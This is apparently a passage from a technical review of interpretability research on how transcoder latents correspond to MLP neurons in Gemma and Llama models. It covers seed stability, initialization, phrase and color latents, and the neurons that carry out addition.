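Neuron-aligned latents make up only 8.9% of the Gemma 3 4B dictionary but 63.8% of its activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, quadrupling the dictionary width raised the number of aligned latents per neuron from 0.9 to 1.5 but lowered their share of activations. Most of the added latents are therefore not neuron-aligned.

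The two-per-neuron pattern holds mainly in later layers. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron-aligned latents make up an average of 22% of active latents in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half. For the narrower Llama 3.1 8B transcoder, the figures are 24% and 34%. In a small Qwen model and a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the share is higher in earlier layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers respond to more unrelated things, which would make copying a single neuron less useful. The gating formula is the same in every layer of these models, so gating alone cannot explain the difference between layers.

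### Training the same transcoder twice

If the remaining latents describe something definite in the layer, a second training run should produce them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as seed-stable if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7. The table compares transcoders with 262,144 latents for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, trained with two different codebases.

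| Encoder | Codebase | Neuron-aligned latents | Seed-stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | First | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK | Second | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU | Second | 13,000 | 67,000 |

In the first row, about 62% of the seed-stable latents are neuron-aligned. Widening this transcoder to a million latents raised the number of stable ones only to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that this is close to the number of sign-split neurons in the layer, 20,480. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since only 48% of those 22,000 latents are neuron-aligned.

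The JumpReLU transcoder does not fit this account. At least 54,000 of its latents recur across seeds without matching any neuron. The second TopK transcoder used the same codebase but had far fewer stable latents, so the difference probably comes from the encoder or its sparsity penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents.

Stability alone does not show that the MLP computes what a latent represents, because both runs train on the same text and could learn the same frequent pattern from it. The Jacobian results for Gemma Scope 2, which also uses JumpReLU, suggest that latents without a matching neuron provide little information about how the layer responds to small changes in its input. But those measurements did not separate the stable latents from the rest.

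A group of latents can be meaningful even if its members change between runs, so instability does not prove that latents are arbitrary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a synthetic example in which dictionaries recover the correct subspace but divide it into different latents each time. The review also reports that, for two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the first one's latents had a match in the second, though that comparison used only decoders and a much smaller dictionary.

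### Latents that stay where they started

Some of the instability in TopK transcoders may come from insufficient training. After 15,000 steps, the encoders of latents without a matching neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with close to zero for neuron-aligned latents. Unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many latents had kept much of their random starting directions. This would make runs with different starting directions learn different latents.

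With JumpReLU training, by contrast, most active latents turned well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. JumpReLU transcoders also left much of their width unused. In a test on about 200,000 tokens, only 262,000 latents in a dictionary of a million were ever active, about the same number as in a dictionary half that size.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized each encoder to one of the neurons' effective encoders plus a little noise. In a dictionary of 256,000 latents, this raised the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. The decoders were initialized to zero, but their share above 0.5 still rose from 12% to 93%. A latent that reads a neuron's input direction therefore tends to learn something close to that neuron's output direction.

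In a transcoder with k = 32 and the same kind of initialization, only about 30% of latents passed the stricter test, which requires the encoder and decoder to both have a similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron. FVU was slightly worse than with random initialization (0.209 instead of 0.195), but KL divergence was better (1.16 instead of 1.29). Two dictionaries with very different latents can therefore replace the layer about equally well, so the number of neuron-aligned latents partly reflects the training method and doesn't directly measure how many latents the layer needs.

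Training can also fail to find the original units even when an exact copy is possible. The student GeGLU layer with the same width as its Gemma teacher matched only 72.6% of the teacher's neurons at a threshold of 0.7. Neither a lack of gates nor a sparsity limit can explain the unmatched neurons, because this student has gates and no such limit.

A test on layers without gates gives a similar result. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories, with ungated ReLU layers that keep only the strongest neurons on each token. One layer had 8,192 neurons with eight active at a time, the same form as a TopK transcoder. They trained a transcoder of the same width and sparsity to imitate it.

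The transcoder reached a normalised squared error of about 0.01, but its latents were not close copies of the neurons. On average, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.564 with a neuron's input direction and 0.709 with its output direction, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. This layer contains no products, so imperfect matches on Gemma or Llama are not by themselves evidence that transcoders have difficulty with gating.

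### Phrases and colors

Some of the extra latents are useful because they represent concepts that no single neuron represents cleanly. The clearest examples are two-word phrases in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, which the chosen transcoder latents matched 75.6% of the time and the chosen neurons never matched.

The neurons still carry information about these phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often a classifier scores text with the full phrase higher than text with only one of its words. The average was 0.85 to 0.89 with a single neuron, depending on the layer, and 0.96 to 0.99 with a single latent. With eight neurons, it was at least 0.98, so the layer seems to spread a phrase over several neurons, while a single transcoder latent can represent it.

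Detecting a two-word phrase is a logical AND, which one ReLU latent can compute. The number of latents needed to detect phrases depends on how many phrases are common and has little to do with the number of neurons. In a billion tokens of web text, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 suitable phrases that each occurred at least 3,000 times, which is more than the number of neurons in the layer.

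Not every transcoder learns such latents. In Qwen 3 4B with ordinary TopK training, the example that most strongly activated the best latent contained the phrase in only 2.6% of cases. That share rose to 21.7% with Matryoshka training, which also requires randomly chosen initial portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. The two transcoders classified the phrases about equally well. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the original model uses the concepts such latents represent.

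The second example comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many color words, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only "red". One latent's decoder was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with weights of 0.68, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The latent seems to separate one meaning of that neuron by combining it with the other three. But the Gemma Scope transcoder had only neuron-aligned latents in the same circuit, and one still mixed "red" with "transparent".

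Many latents seem to be related to a few neurons. When a latent in the Gemma Scope transcoder was active, its closest neuron was among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was in that group 75% of the time. Latents that match no single neuron may therefore describe combinations of neurons, although these percentages also include latents that do match a single neuron.

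### Two accounts of addition

Transcoders can divide up addition in very different ways. One way is to use lookup latents, each covering one pair of final digits, like the latent that Lindsey and colleagues found in a Claude model for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Computing just the final digit of a sum would take 100 of these latents. Lindsey and colleagues argue that a transcoder covering all of a model's computation this way would need an "astronomical number of features" and many more parameters than the model itself.

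Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers with a small set of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose outputs lie largely in a subspace that holds the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

The 28 neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same position. Moving around a circle by the sum of two angles requires products, as in

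cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

A gated neuron can compute such a product. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for plain addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, for example, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. On these questions, about 17 of the neurons read one quantity through the gate projection and the other through the up projection. In plain addition, all 28 read both numbers through both projections. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be because earlier layers have already begun to combine the numbers.

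Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for this layer. Using the same test of output directions, they selected 50, 48 and 87 latents. When they subtracted the 87 latents' contributions from the MLP's output, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy to 23.6%.

Of these 87 latents, 63 have decoders that closely match one of the neurons, an average of 2.25 per neuron. These 63 also tend to be active for the same pairs of numbers as the neurons they match. On this task, the transcoder uses far fewer latents to match each neuron than a full lookup table would.

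The 63 stronger latents account for only part of the effect. Subtracting their contributions alone lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, to 75.2%. Subtracting only the contributions of the other 24, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider artifacts of incomplete training, had no noticeable effect. But subtracting the contributions of both groups lowered accuracy by 64 points. The weaker latents may therefore contain partly redundant information that matters once the stronger ones are removed.

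These results do not contradict the finding of lookup latents in Claude, because the models, the transcoders and the methods of selecting latents all differ. The experiment also tested only plain addition, not the questions about months and hours, where the multiplication of two separate quantities is clearest.

### Is there more than one latent for each sign?

A closer approximation of a product needs several latents with the same directions but different thresholds. The definition of neuron-aligned ignores thresholds, so a neuron approximated this way would have several aligned latents for each sign. The median is two per neuron, which is too few for this, and nobody appears to have reported such a set of latents in a trained transcoder.

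In the closest example, two latents match the same sign of a neuron in layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B that tracks a character's position in a line of text. The latents are most active at slightly different positions, so they seem to divide the neuron's inputs by position, whereas a bundle would divide them by the strength of the product.

One latent per sign may be adequate because each has to cover only strong activations. In layer 22, the median neuron-aligned latent is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest. For example, if g and u are equal and rise from 1 to 3, their product rises from 1 to 9, and a latent computing 2(g + u) − 3.5 stays within 0.5 of it.

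The approximation is worse when g and u differ. At g = 3 and u = 1, this latent gives 4.5, while the true product is 3. The matching latent for the negative sign computes 2(g − u) − 3.5 = 0.5, and subtracting it brings the total down to 4. A closer match would take more latents.

Sparsity also discourages bundles, because a strong product would activate several latents at once. When only 47 latents are active per token, using one to represent another neuron may reduce the error more than using it to refine a neuron that already has a latent. If so, a transcoder with a higher L0 should have more aligned latents per neuron. The denser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for this layer, with an L0 of 154, has 3.3 aligned latents per neuron at a threshold of 0.6, compared with 2.3 for the sparser one. The additional latents could be the beginnings of bundles, or they could be extra copies that respond in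 different contexts.

Gemma 3 27B would be the best model to examine, since its transcoder has 4.5 aligned latents per neuron, more than twice the two needed for one per sign. A researcher could group the latents that match the same neuron and sign and plot each one's activation against g + u. If the latents switch on at successively higher values regardless of the text, they form a bundle. If they switch on at similar values but in different contexts, they divide the neuron's activity by meaning.
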